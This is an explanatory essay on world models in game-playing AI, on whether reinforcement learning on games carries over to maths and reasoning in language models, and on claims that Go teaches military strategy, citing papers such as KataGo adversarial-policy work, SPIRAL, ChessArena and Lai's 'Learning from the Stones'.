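Leela learned from games played with the help of a search, so its look-ahead might be an imitation of that search. Sokoban agents provide a separate test. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and a box pushed into a corner may be stuck there permanently. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned by trial and error, without a tree search or rules for predicting the effects of its moves.

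Researchers trained linear probes on the activations of an agent that plays a game of pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route across the level. The agent extended the route over successive rounds of computation, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. This is evidence that the agent represented a plan and that the plan influenced its behaviour.

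AlphaZero, Leela and the Sokoban agent all receive the current position as input, whereas Othello-GPT received only the moves played so far and had to infer the position from them. Othello is played with black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from millions of random games. It was trained only to predict a legal next move, not to win.

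A linear probe misidentified the contents of about 20% of squares, but a more complicated probe was wrong on only 1.7%. Li and colleagues then changed the model's activations to represent the board with a disc flipped, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on that altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it, so the model was using its internal board to choose legal moves.

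The more complicated probe left some doubt about how much of the board state the model represented and how much the probe computed itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the first linear probes had been trained to read whether each disc was black or white, while the model recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move. When the researchers changed the labels to match, linear probes identified about 99% of squares correctly. The earlier failure came from the choice of labels, which shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent.

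Engineers can also deliberately train a network to model a board. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on text about chess, a chess variant, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it outputs the next position, which clearly makes it a world model of the board. The researchers could therefore run a tree search using the model's predictions instead of hand-written rules, and with this search the model reached grandmaster level at chess.

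### Models with parts missing

A network can make excellent predictions from an incomplete representation of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by examining what a trained network learns easily next. They gave it a few examples of a new task whose answers depended only on the state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board. If the network has organised its knowledge around the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, even when neither list was among the examples.

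Their Othello models often failed this test because they tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it sometimes produced the wrong one, but with exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The original training had only required predicting legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap outside games. A model they trained on the paths of planets predicted those paths well, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

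These results are compatible with the Othello-GPT experiments. A probe can find the contents of most squares in a model's activations even if the model doesn't rely on the whole board when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues' test is more relevant to reusing a game-trained network on another problem, because it measures how the network applies what it has learned to a new task.

Planning tasks show how much depends on the training examples. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained language models to move blocks, one at a time, into a given arrangement. Some models learned from the most efficient plans. Others learned from random sequences of valid actions, or from random sequences that never returned to an earlier arrangement. After training on problems with three to five blocks, the models had the following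 results:

| Training plans | Solved similar problems | Ranked every valid action above every invalid one | Solved problems with 6 blocks | Solved problems with 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Efficient | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The models trained on efficient plans solved every familiar problem but were poor at recognising which other actions were possible. Efficient plans contain only useful actions, so training on them did little to make the models assign a high probability to the rest. Yet probes trained on the activations of all three kinds of model could distinguish valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. The probes could also detect whether the robot arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on top of which.

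The models trained on random plans were the best at ranking actions and the worst at larger problems. No single one of these measurements shows that a model understands blocks well enough to handle a new situation. Success on familiar problems was the least informative, because all three kinds of model were nearly perfect on them.

### A group of stones that KataGo misjudges

KataGo has a much more serious weakness than one would expect from a superhuman Go player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's parameters fixed, so the opponent could keep looking for mistakes that KataGo would repeat. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

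The opponent isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it. Its most effective strategy is to build a small, safe group of stones and let KataGo surround it. The opponent then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and the opponent captures the whole ring.

More search helps KataGo, but the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 out of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

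Several defences have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested a version of KataGo trained on examples of the ring attack, another trained against a series of new attackers, and a Go program with a different kind of network. Some withstood the original attack, but new opponents trained against them won between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly with variations on the same strategy.

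These defeats show that KataGo's model of the board can be badly wrong about a group of stones in plain view, even though the rules of Go haven't changed and its search applies them exactly. They don't show that it has no model, since a program without one could hardly beat professionals. Self-play rarely produced positions in which misjudging such a group hurt KataGo's results, much as ignoring the coin rarely or never lowered an agent's reward in CoinRun's training levels.

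### When an agent must have a world model

The experiments so far looked for world models in particular networks. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how that environment works.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another must stay the same over time. The agent must also accept many different goals, including long sequences of smaller ones. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.2, for example, is at least 80% as likely to succeed as a perfect one.

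To illustrate the reconstruction, suppose a door opens 30% of the time when pushed. Over 100 pushes, the agent can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If *k* is 10, a good agent should choose "more than 10". If *k* is 50, it should choose "at most 50". By varying *k* and finding where the agent switches, we can infer that it expects about 30 openings without looking inside it.

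If *P* is the true probability of a change and *P̂* is the estimate we get from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues show that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *n* is now the length of the longest goals the agent can handle. For the door and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 if *n* is 101 and about 0.02 if *n* is 1,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. For agents that handle only goals with a single step, the theorem guarantees nothing about these probabilities.

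The result is about information in the agent's choices, so it doesn't show that a particular layer contains a map or that a probe would find one. It also doesn't apply directly to AlphaGo Zero, which pursues one outcome and can't be directed toward others. Go doesn't fit the assumptions either, because its rules forbid returning to an earlier position.

If a more flexible Go program could produce any achievable pattern of stones on request, and a version of the theorem covered it, its choices would reveal the probability that one arrangement of stones follows another after a given move. The states in that calculation would still be board positions. An agent that could reliably achieve many different goals in an office building would need a model of the building, but a Go program would not.

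### Which environment the model describes

The same limit applies to probing a Go network for facts about its surroundings. Suppose a researcher tries to predict the computer's temperature from AlphaGo Zero's activations. If the temperature is unrelated to the board position, no probe can do better than guessing the average, which gives an *r*² of 0.

Game records can also carry information about the players. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the text of human chess games. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict their moves because strong and weak players tend to play differently. When Karvonen shifted the model's activations towards higher skill, it won up to 2.6 times as often. The model had learned something about people, but only a trait that shows up in their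 chess moves.

A Go program trained by self-play has no comparable reason to learn about human players, and even less reason to learn about land or armies, which don't affect the positions in its games. KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point are a model of territory in the Go player's sense, and training tied them only to the final arrangement of stones. To use the forecasts on a real piece of land, somebody would have to represent it as stones on a grid, and KataGo would predict what would happen there if the rules of Go applied.

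## Whether skill learned in games transfers to other tasks

Even if a Go network models only its board, learning to play games might produce abilities that are useful elsewhere. Some of AlphaGo's developers have long expected this, though mostly they expect the learning method to be useful for other tasks, rather than the trained player.

### The case for games as a training ground

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a video game designer before he co-founded DeepMind. Games suit AI research because a program can practise as often as its computers allow, and nobody has to judge how well it did.

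In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues proposed that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would develop most of the abilities we associate with intelligence, because it would need them to get the reward. A squirrel that is good at getting nuts has to recognise them and remember where it buried them. In Go, a smaller example, programmers used to work separately on openings, tactics and endgames, whereas AlphaZero got a reward only for winning and became good at all of them.

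Whether skill learned in a game transfers to other tasks depends a lot on how rich the environment is. By this reasoning, a program rewarded only for winning at Go should learn only what helps it win at Go.

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, took the argument further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Language models learn mainly by imitating text that people wrote. The two think that good text is running out and that imitation can't take a model far beyond what people already know. AlphaZero, by contrast, found strategies that human players hadn't. Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on its user's resting heart rate.

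They also acknowledge that AlphaZero and similar programs never progressed from simulations to real problems. A simulated game is a closed problem with one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define. They propose closing this gap by letting agents learn in the world itself. That proposal gives no reason to expect much on real problems from a network that has only played Go.

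### Algorithm, parameters and concepts

The learning algorithm, the trained parameters or the concepts that the player learned could transfer from a game to another task. Evidence that one of these transfers is weak evidence of whether the others do.

AlphaZero is good evidence that one algorithm can learn different games, since it worked for chess, shogi and Go with few changes. It provides no evidence on whether the parameters learned in one game help with another, because every instance started from random parameters. If skill at Go were useful in chess, a network that had already learned Go should learn chess faster than an untrained one.

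A player can learn concepts from another player without being able to copy its parameters. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzle solutions may have learned some of the concepts it used, though only for use in chess. Giving up a valuable piece for a better position might also be a useful idea in business, but someone would have to work out what counts as a piece or a position there.

### What self-play needs

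Learning by self-play requires exact rules, fast simulation and a clear result. If AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games averaged 200 moves, its search ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. A company that tried to learn negotiation the same way would need about 400,000 years to complete 4.9 million negotiations, one after another, at a month each.

| What self-play needs | Go | Proofs a computer can check | Negotiating a merger |
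|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | No, either side can raise a new issue |
| Cheap simulation | Yes | Yes | No, each attempt takes months |
| A clear result | Win or loss | The proof passes or fails | People may disagree for years about who did well |

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) partly removed the need for exact rules by learning to predict the results of its moves, and it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. But it still needed an environment in which it could play millions of games. A company could train an AI negotiator against a program that plays the other side, but the negotiator would learn what works on that program, which may not work on people.

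The method's clearest successes outside games have been on problems that meet all three conditions. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, by playing a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the procedure, and the program scores better if it needs fewer moves. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the usual method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found a procedure that takes 47, for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

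AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into Lean. Silver and Sutton use it as an example of learning from experience, because it began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

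AlphaTensor and AlphaProof had no opponent, so they practised on the problem itself. People first turned each problem into something like a game, and DeepMind then trained a new network for it. This supports Hassabis and Silver's hope for the algorithms, but neither program used anything a network had learned from Go.

### What chess lessons do for children

A child uses the same brain for chess and maths, so studies of chess lessons can test whether chess skill itself transfers to maths. Researchers use the term "far transfer" for transfer between tasks that have little in common on the surface, such as chess and arithmetic.

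The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). Pupils who took chess lessons later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than pupils who didn't, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group.

However, almost none of the studies had an active control group, meaning pupils who spent the same time on another new activity. Without one, we can't tell whether the pupils benefited from chess or from the excitement of doing something new with an enthusiastic teacher.

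Sala and Gobet then reported two experiments of their own in *Does Chess Instruction Improve Mathematical Problem-Solving Ability?* (2017). In one, 233 pupils aged about eight to ten learned chess, learned draughts or had their normal lessons. After 25 hours of chess, the chess group was not significantly better at maths problems than either of the others. The other experiment had 52 pupils and used Go instead of draughts. The Go players did slightly worse at maths than the chess players and the pupils who had learned no game, but the differences were again not significant.

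An experiment with 52 children could easily miss a small effect, and 25 hours is little compared with the years a strong player spends on chess. But in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reported that the apparent benefits of music lessons and memory training also shrank as the controls improved.

### Language models that train on games

A language model can play a game and answer written questions, such as those in a maths test, with the same parameters, so researchers can measure whether training on one changes its results on the other. They can't do this with a Go network, because it has no way to read the questions.

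Five recent experiments did this with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All five used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out reasoning and then a move or an answer, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes text and images, on two simple tasks. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model has to identify the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it is given two pictures of an object and has to determine whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training used 36,000 examples of each task and no maths problems.

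*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a form of self-play closer to AlphaZero's. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. It got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and training subtracted from each score the average for that side of that game. This correction matters because moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence that the model played well. Without the correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and its results on other tasks fell.

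Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games but suspected that a model could win them with rules of thumb, such as "king beats queen", that are useless elsewhere. They had GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning and adjusted the training signal to

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

*A*<sub>game</sub> is the corrected result of the game. The rating φ runs from 0 for reasoning that applies only to this game to 1 for general reasoning. The rating ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning develops from turn to turn. Suppose the model wins a game and *A*<sub>game</sub> is 0.9. If its reasoning was specific to the game and didn't develop (φ = 0, ψ = 0), the model learns nothing from the win. If GPT-4 gave the reasoning the highest ratings (φ = 1, ψ = 1), the signal is 1.1.

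For *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate both conversations about chess and the reasoning that language models produced while playing one another on their platform. They then trained it to choose moves, using Stockfish's evaluations as the reward.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used the broadest selection of games. In *GlyphBench*, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks, including arcade, navigation and survival games, which they presented as grids of text symbols. The model played about 100,000 games in all.

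The results vary widely:

| Starting model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Snake and Rotation | Maths questions with images | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Snake and Rotation | Arithmetic about scenes of 3D objects | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Three text games, by self-play | Eight maths, science and general tests | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Three text games, by self-play | The same eight tests | 60.4% | 61.8% |
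| Qwen3-4B-Base | The same games, with GPT-4's ratings | AIME 2024, a maths competition | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chess | Logic puzzles | 25.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chess | AIME 2025 | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 game tasks | Reasoning Gym, a set of 31 kinds of problem | 56.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 game tasks | Recent maths competitions | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the improvement from 10% to 20% means the model solved six instead of three. When Feng and colleagues repeated the original self-play method, the score on another competition, AMC 2023, fell from 50% to 45%. The SPIRAL researchers had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on that competition with the same starting model. Neither result is a reliable measure of how much the method helps.

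The chess-trained model's results are uneven too. ChessArena reports in its main text that the model improved at programming, but the detailed results show an unchanged score on LiveCodeBench, the test the main text mentions. The model got slightly worse at two other programming tests and at reading comprehension.

### An active control group for models

To find out whether a model gained from playing games in particular, one can train a copy of it on something else for the same amount of time, just as Sala and Gobet had some children learn draughts. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did this. They trained one copy of their model on 100 maths problems and another on 100 programming problems, with the same method:

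| Training | Score on Reasoning Gym | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | – |
| Programming | 59.0% | 2.9 points |
| Maths | 62.3% | 6.3 points |
| Games | 63.5% | 7.4 points |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on maths (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), but maths training produced most of the same gain. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The researchers trained each copy once, so a second run might reverse the order. When they shortened the maximum answer length to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens (fragments of text), the maths-trained copy scored higher.

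The largest gain in *Play to Generalize* looks similar. Training on Snake alone raised the model's score on arithmetic about 3D scenes from 54.9% to 82.6%. Xie and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same starting model on maths or other reasoning problems, and these scored 79.3%, 82.4% and 83.4%. Several kinds of training could evidently supply what the starting model lacked.

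Ordinary training in following instructions can improve a model about as much as training on games does, even at playing games. In the SPIRAL experiment, game training most helped base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering requests. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points on the eight tests, while two models already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 and 1.4. At tic-tac-toe, the base model won 17.5% of its games against a version of Google's Gemini, fewer than a player that chose moves at random (24.5%). Across six different games, the base model won 18.7% of the time, the game-trained model 59.5%, and a model with instruction training but no game training 57.6%. A base model may lose many games simply because it fails to state a legal move in the required form.

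The chess experiment provides better evidence that something specific carried over. Maths practice alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on logic puzzles only from 25.9% to 28.0%. When the model first learned to imitate chess reasoning, it scored 42.4% after the same kind of maths practice and 48.0% after chess practice. The imitation stage therefore made a large difference, and the subject of the later practice mattered less. But the reasoning it imitated was written by language models, so Qwen3-8B may have learned a methodical way of writing out its reasoning that has little to do with chess.

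### What changed in the answers

ChessArena compares a model's answers to logic puzzles from before and after chess training. In a typical puzzle, four people with different jobs, phones and favourite books live in a row of houses, and the model has to work out from ten clues who lives where. Before training, the model went through the clues once and gave an answer that broke two of them. Afterwards, it divided the problem into steps, tried placing people in different houses and checked every clue at the end. These habits help with puzzles whether or not the model has learned anything about strategy.

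Snake training also made answers longer, partly because of the instructions. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write advice for the Snake prompts, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Snake training raised the score on maths questions by 1.7 points with the advice and 0.3 points without it, so most of this small gain depended on advice to treat the game as a maths problem. The advice made much less difference to questions about 3D scenes, where the gain was over 25 points either way.

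Answers in the GlyphBench experiment became shorter, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The average length on Reasoning Gym fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and the proportion of answers that reached the length limit fell by 16 points, from 22.6% to 6.5%. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points, so finishing more answers could account for the entire gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that maths and programming practice also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this can't by itself explain why practice on games did slightly better than either.

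The SPIRAL researchers offer an explanation closer to the idea of transferable skill. They had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. One was calculating expected values. In the poker game, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and lose two:

$$EV(\text{fold}) = -1 \qquad EV(\text{call}) = 0 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = -2$$

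Late in training, the model calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of maths solutions. It worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. Transfer could explain these figures, but so could the model becoming more careful in general. Working through cases is also a standard technique in the mathematical writing that language models learn from, so the model may not have learned it from poker.

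### Abilities the model already had

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on a newer maths competition, and models from two other families, Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse.

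Random rewards can't tell a model which answers are right, so any improvement must come from somewhere else. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Training methods often limit how far one update can change the probability of a response. This limit, called clipping, may favour habits that the model already has, such as solving maths problems by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the main effect as a change in how varied the model's responses are.
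- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers.
- Stronger models may simply be easier to improve. In this view, clipping has too small an effect to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family benefit as well.

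*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how the effect depends on a model's earlier training by using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages. The earliest versions barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy when they used versions from the middle of training. Apparently, a model must already have learned a good deal before random rewards can help it.

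All five experiments with games used Qwen models, so some of their gains may have a similar cause. The best evidence against this is a control in the Snake experiment. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, the average score rose only from 49.1% to 49.4%, whereas correct moves raised it to 62.3%, so the model needed accurate feedback about the game. But a different Qwen model was the one that improved so much with random rewards, and we can't infer from this result how the others would respond.

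SPIRAL had a weaker control, in which the model played against an opponent that moved at random, and training collapsed. This differs from a random reward because good moves still win more often than bad ones. The results with other models are more helpful. Octothinker-8B-Base, which derives from Llama, gained 8 points, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Memorised MATH-500 problems also can't account for much of the improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base, which gained 4.8 points on that test and 10.5 on average across all eight tests.

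Random rewards alone therefore explain these results poorly. More plausibly, accurate feedback from a game helps a model use abilities it already has, such as working step by step, checking its answer and finishing in time. Feedback from maths problems often does the same. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives models new abilities.

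### Whether any of the gains are strategic

Strategic understanding concerns other actors, but maths problems, logic puzzles and programming tasks don't involve any. A model could therefore improve on all of these tests without learning anything about strategy.

Unfamiliar games are a closer test because some of them have opponents. The SPIRAL model won 49.6% of its Truth and Deception games against Gemini before training on three other games, and 84.0% after. The model with ordinary instruction training won 75.5%, so game training may have helped here, though again less than the comparison with the base model suggests.

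SPIRAL also tests models trained on one game each and argues that every game develops its own skill. When these models played one another, the tic-tac-toe specialist was the best at Snake, which the paper classes as another spatial game. Against Gemini, however, the tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation specialists won 28.1%, 27.7% and 26.4% of their Snake games. If tic-tac-toe teaches a spatial skill that is useful in Snake, the benefit against that opponent was very small.

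The chess-trained model nearly doubled its score on logic puzzles, but probably not because it had mastered chess strategy. It solved only 10.5% of chess puzzles, and it played well only when the prompt listed the legal moves. Without the list, about one in eight of its moves was illegal. ChessArena suggests that the model may still rely on memorisation instead of strategic understanding.

These five experiments tested models on written problems, questions about images, programming tasks and other games, but none measured strategic success in the physical world. A direct test could have a game-trained model negotiate with people over real goods, and compare its results with those of a copy given the same amount of training on maths instead.

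## Go, territory and war

The experiments with language models did not test strategy in the physical world. Writers have claimed for decades that Go teaches human players real strategy. If they are right, a program that plays Go better than anyone might have learned something a general could use.

### Reading a war as a game of Go

Scott Boorman was a 19-year-old Harvard student when he wrote *The Protracted Game* (1969), which interprets Mao Zedong's revolutionary campaigns as a game of Go. According to a 2016 post of the same name by the sociologist Kieran Healy, Boorman thought Go resembled guerrilla war because both are long, both are fought between scattered, interlocking groups with no front line or safe rear area, and both allow a side that loses badly in one place to recover in another. In chess, by contrast, one tactical mistake is fatal against perfect play.

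Go players usually start in the corners, move along the sides and then enter the centre, because the edges of the board help to enclose territory. Boorman thought Mao had followed the same order. He compared the corners and edges to the mountains and deserts where Mao had his bases. He also applied the analogy to politics, with the peasantry as the edge and the middle class as the centre.

The Spectator's review, *Fighting stones* (1970), called the comparison between Go and war ingenious but asked what it added. Both require a firm base and in both numbers count, but nobody has to learn this from Go. The reviewer argued that the principles of a board game are easy, and that a master is better than a weak player at applying them to an exact position. That skill depends on details of the board, so any valid comparison with war can only be a platitude.

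In *Thoughts on the Relationship of Go to On China by Henry Kissinger* (2011), the Go writer Peter Shotwell finds that Boorman's comparison changes from chapter to chapter, with the Communists playing White in 1927 and Black against the Japanese. One diagram of Manchuria in 1946 resembles the war mainly because Boorman left out White's last move. In another, Boorman compares the trapped Nationalist armies to a surrounded group of stones. A strong player would consider sacrificing such a group to gain something at the side of the board, but the real armies couldn't do this. Shotwell adds that Mao's many volumes mention Go only three times, and that Mao was fighting for all of China, while a Go player needs only slightly more than half the board to win.

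In *Learning from the Stones* (2004), David Lai of the US Air War College recommends Go to American leaders as a way to understand Chinese strategy, especially the concept of *shi*. The word has no exact English equivalent, but it covers combining regular and surprising moves, building up overwhelming force, creating a favourable situation and keeping the initiative.

Lai compares moves in a game between two Chinese professionals to events in war and diplomacy. Black places the fourth stone in an area White has claimed, without making an immediate threat. Lai compares this to China's building of sports stadiums in Africa in the 1960s, which he thinks helped China win African votes for its entry to the United Nations in 1971. Later in the game, he compares an isolated white stone to Taiwan. He writes that the sensible plan for White is to use the stone as a bargaining chip, because White would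 have to give up too much to rescue it.

Comparing Taiwan to a Go stone leaves out that Taiwan has its own army and government and can refuse to be a bargaining chip. Lai also chose his comparisons after the events, so their fit is weak evidence that a Go player would have predicted those events.

Other games fit China's behavior just as well as Go does. Richard Bozulich, who writes books about Go, argues in *Kissinger on China and Go* that China's leaders behave more like chess players than Go players, because they protect the Communist Party as chess players protect the king. He compares their use of foreign railway technology to shogi, in which a captured piece joins the side that captured it. He doesn't think they consciously use any of these games. In his view, Go's strategic ideas mostly match common-sense maxims, and world leaders would think much as they do even if Go had never existed.

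Lai could still be right that Go helps Americans understand how some Chinese strategists think. But that would reflect what people have read and discussed, and it wouldn't mean that a strong Go player is a good strategist.

### What Chinese officers saw in AlphaGo

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol led to high-level seminars in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military, describes the reaction in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) and in a longer report, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She writes that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but a game shaped its thinking about AI. Influential strategists took AlphaGo's success as proof that AI could analyze and plan at a level comparable to what war requires. One commentary she quotes likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander.

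Some PLA writers expected war to speed up until people could no longer follow it, a point they called a battlefield "singularity". Others warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose uses that met real needs. Kania described AlphaGo as narrow AI and expected new uses for its techniques, not for the program itself.

Later Chinese writers put more emphasis on the differences between Go and war. A 2020 article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned that armies routinely attack each other's systems, that false data can mislead algorithms, and that a misjudgment by an automated system making strategic decisions could be devastating. In *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) list several ways in which military wargames differ from Go. In wargames, the two sides have different forces, chance plays a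 more realistic part, and decisions carry high risks.

Wargames have become the usual next step after Go. *From Chess to Warfighting* (2021), by 謝沛學 of a Taiwanese defence institute, describes how researchers moved from Go to real-time strategy games and then to computer wargames. He argues that AI must prove itself in wargames before it can help with military decisions. An article published by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense reports that Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led the design of a wargaming system at the PLA's National Defense University, was exploring how to add AI, for instance to create a more capable simulated enemy. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese naval journal, 張志威 writes that PLA wargaming now relies on data and competing algorithms, and recommends that Taiwan's navy respond with contaminated data and tactical deception, neither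 of which has an equivalent in Go.

These projects treat AlphaGo as evidence for a training method. A program that could command simulated brigades would have learned to do so from wargames, and would be only as good as their rules.

### Giving up a corner to gain the centre

Many Go players would say that the game's most useful lesson for a general is to accept a local loss in return for influence elsewhere. Influence is the effect strong stones have on the open space around them, and it can later become territory. In Lai's example game, White secures a corner while Black builds a position facing the centre, and Black wins by 3¾ points.

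AlphaGo Zero is very good at exchanges such as giving up a corner for an advantage elsewhere on the board. It compares its chance of winning if it keeps the corner with its chance if it gives the corner up, and both estimates concern the same board.

Suppose a general wants to use the idea to decide whether to move her troops from a port they hold to a mountain pass that controls the roads to three towns. The port seems to correspond to a corner in Go, and the pass seems to correspond to influence.

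She must first decide what a stone stands for. If it is a battalion, it should be able to move, but stones stay where they are. If it is a village under her control, she can't send it to the pass. She also has to decide which roads count as lines on the board, and whether a large town gets one point or ten.

In Go, both players see every stone, but a general may not know whether the enemy has 500 soldiers near a pass or 5,000. If she drew a board for each possibility, she would still have to estimate how likely each one was and allow for the enemy's attempts to mislead her.

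Supply also works differently in Go than in war. A group's liberties are a little like supply lines, since the group dies when the last one is filled. But a group that securely encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, however long the opponent surrounds it, whereas a besieged garrison would eventually run out of food and ammunition. If her supplies arrive through the port, giving it up could also make the pass impossible to hold.

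The rules of Go don't change during a game, but in the campaign a neighbouring country could close its border, or the enemy could get drones that fly over the mountains. Either change would make the pass much less valuable. The two sides also don't have to take turns.

Finally, someone must decide what counts as winning. Suppose the general's staff values the port at 10 and the pass at 15, so trading the port for the pass gains 5. If her government also counts abandoning the port's residents as a loss of 8, the trade is worth −3. The enemy may not want territory at all, and may be satisfied if the war becomes too expensive for her to continue. Go players agree on the scoring rules before they start, so they can settle such questions by counting.

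After making all these decisions, the general could draw a position on a 19-by-19 board and enter it into KataGo, which would return a move as a point on the grid. Another officer who used stones for villages instead of battalions might draw a different position and get the opposite advice. KataGo couldn't determine which drawing was better, because its input includes neither the map nor the reasons for either drawing.

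Lai says Japanese writers compare trading a corner for influence to firms competing for market share. The same black stones could therefore stand for soldiers or supermarkets. With the same settings, KataGo would process the position the same way in either case, so the military meaning comes entirely from the person who drew it.

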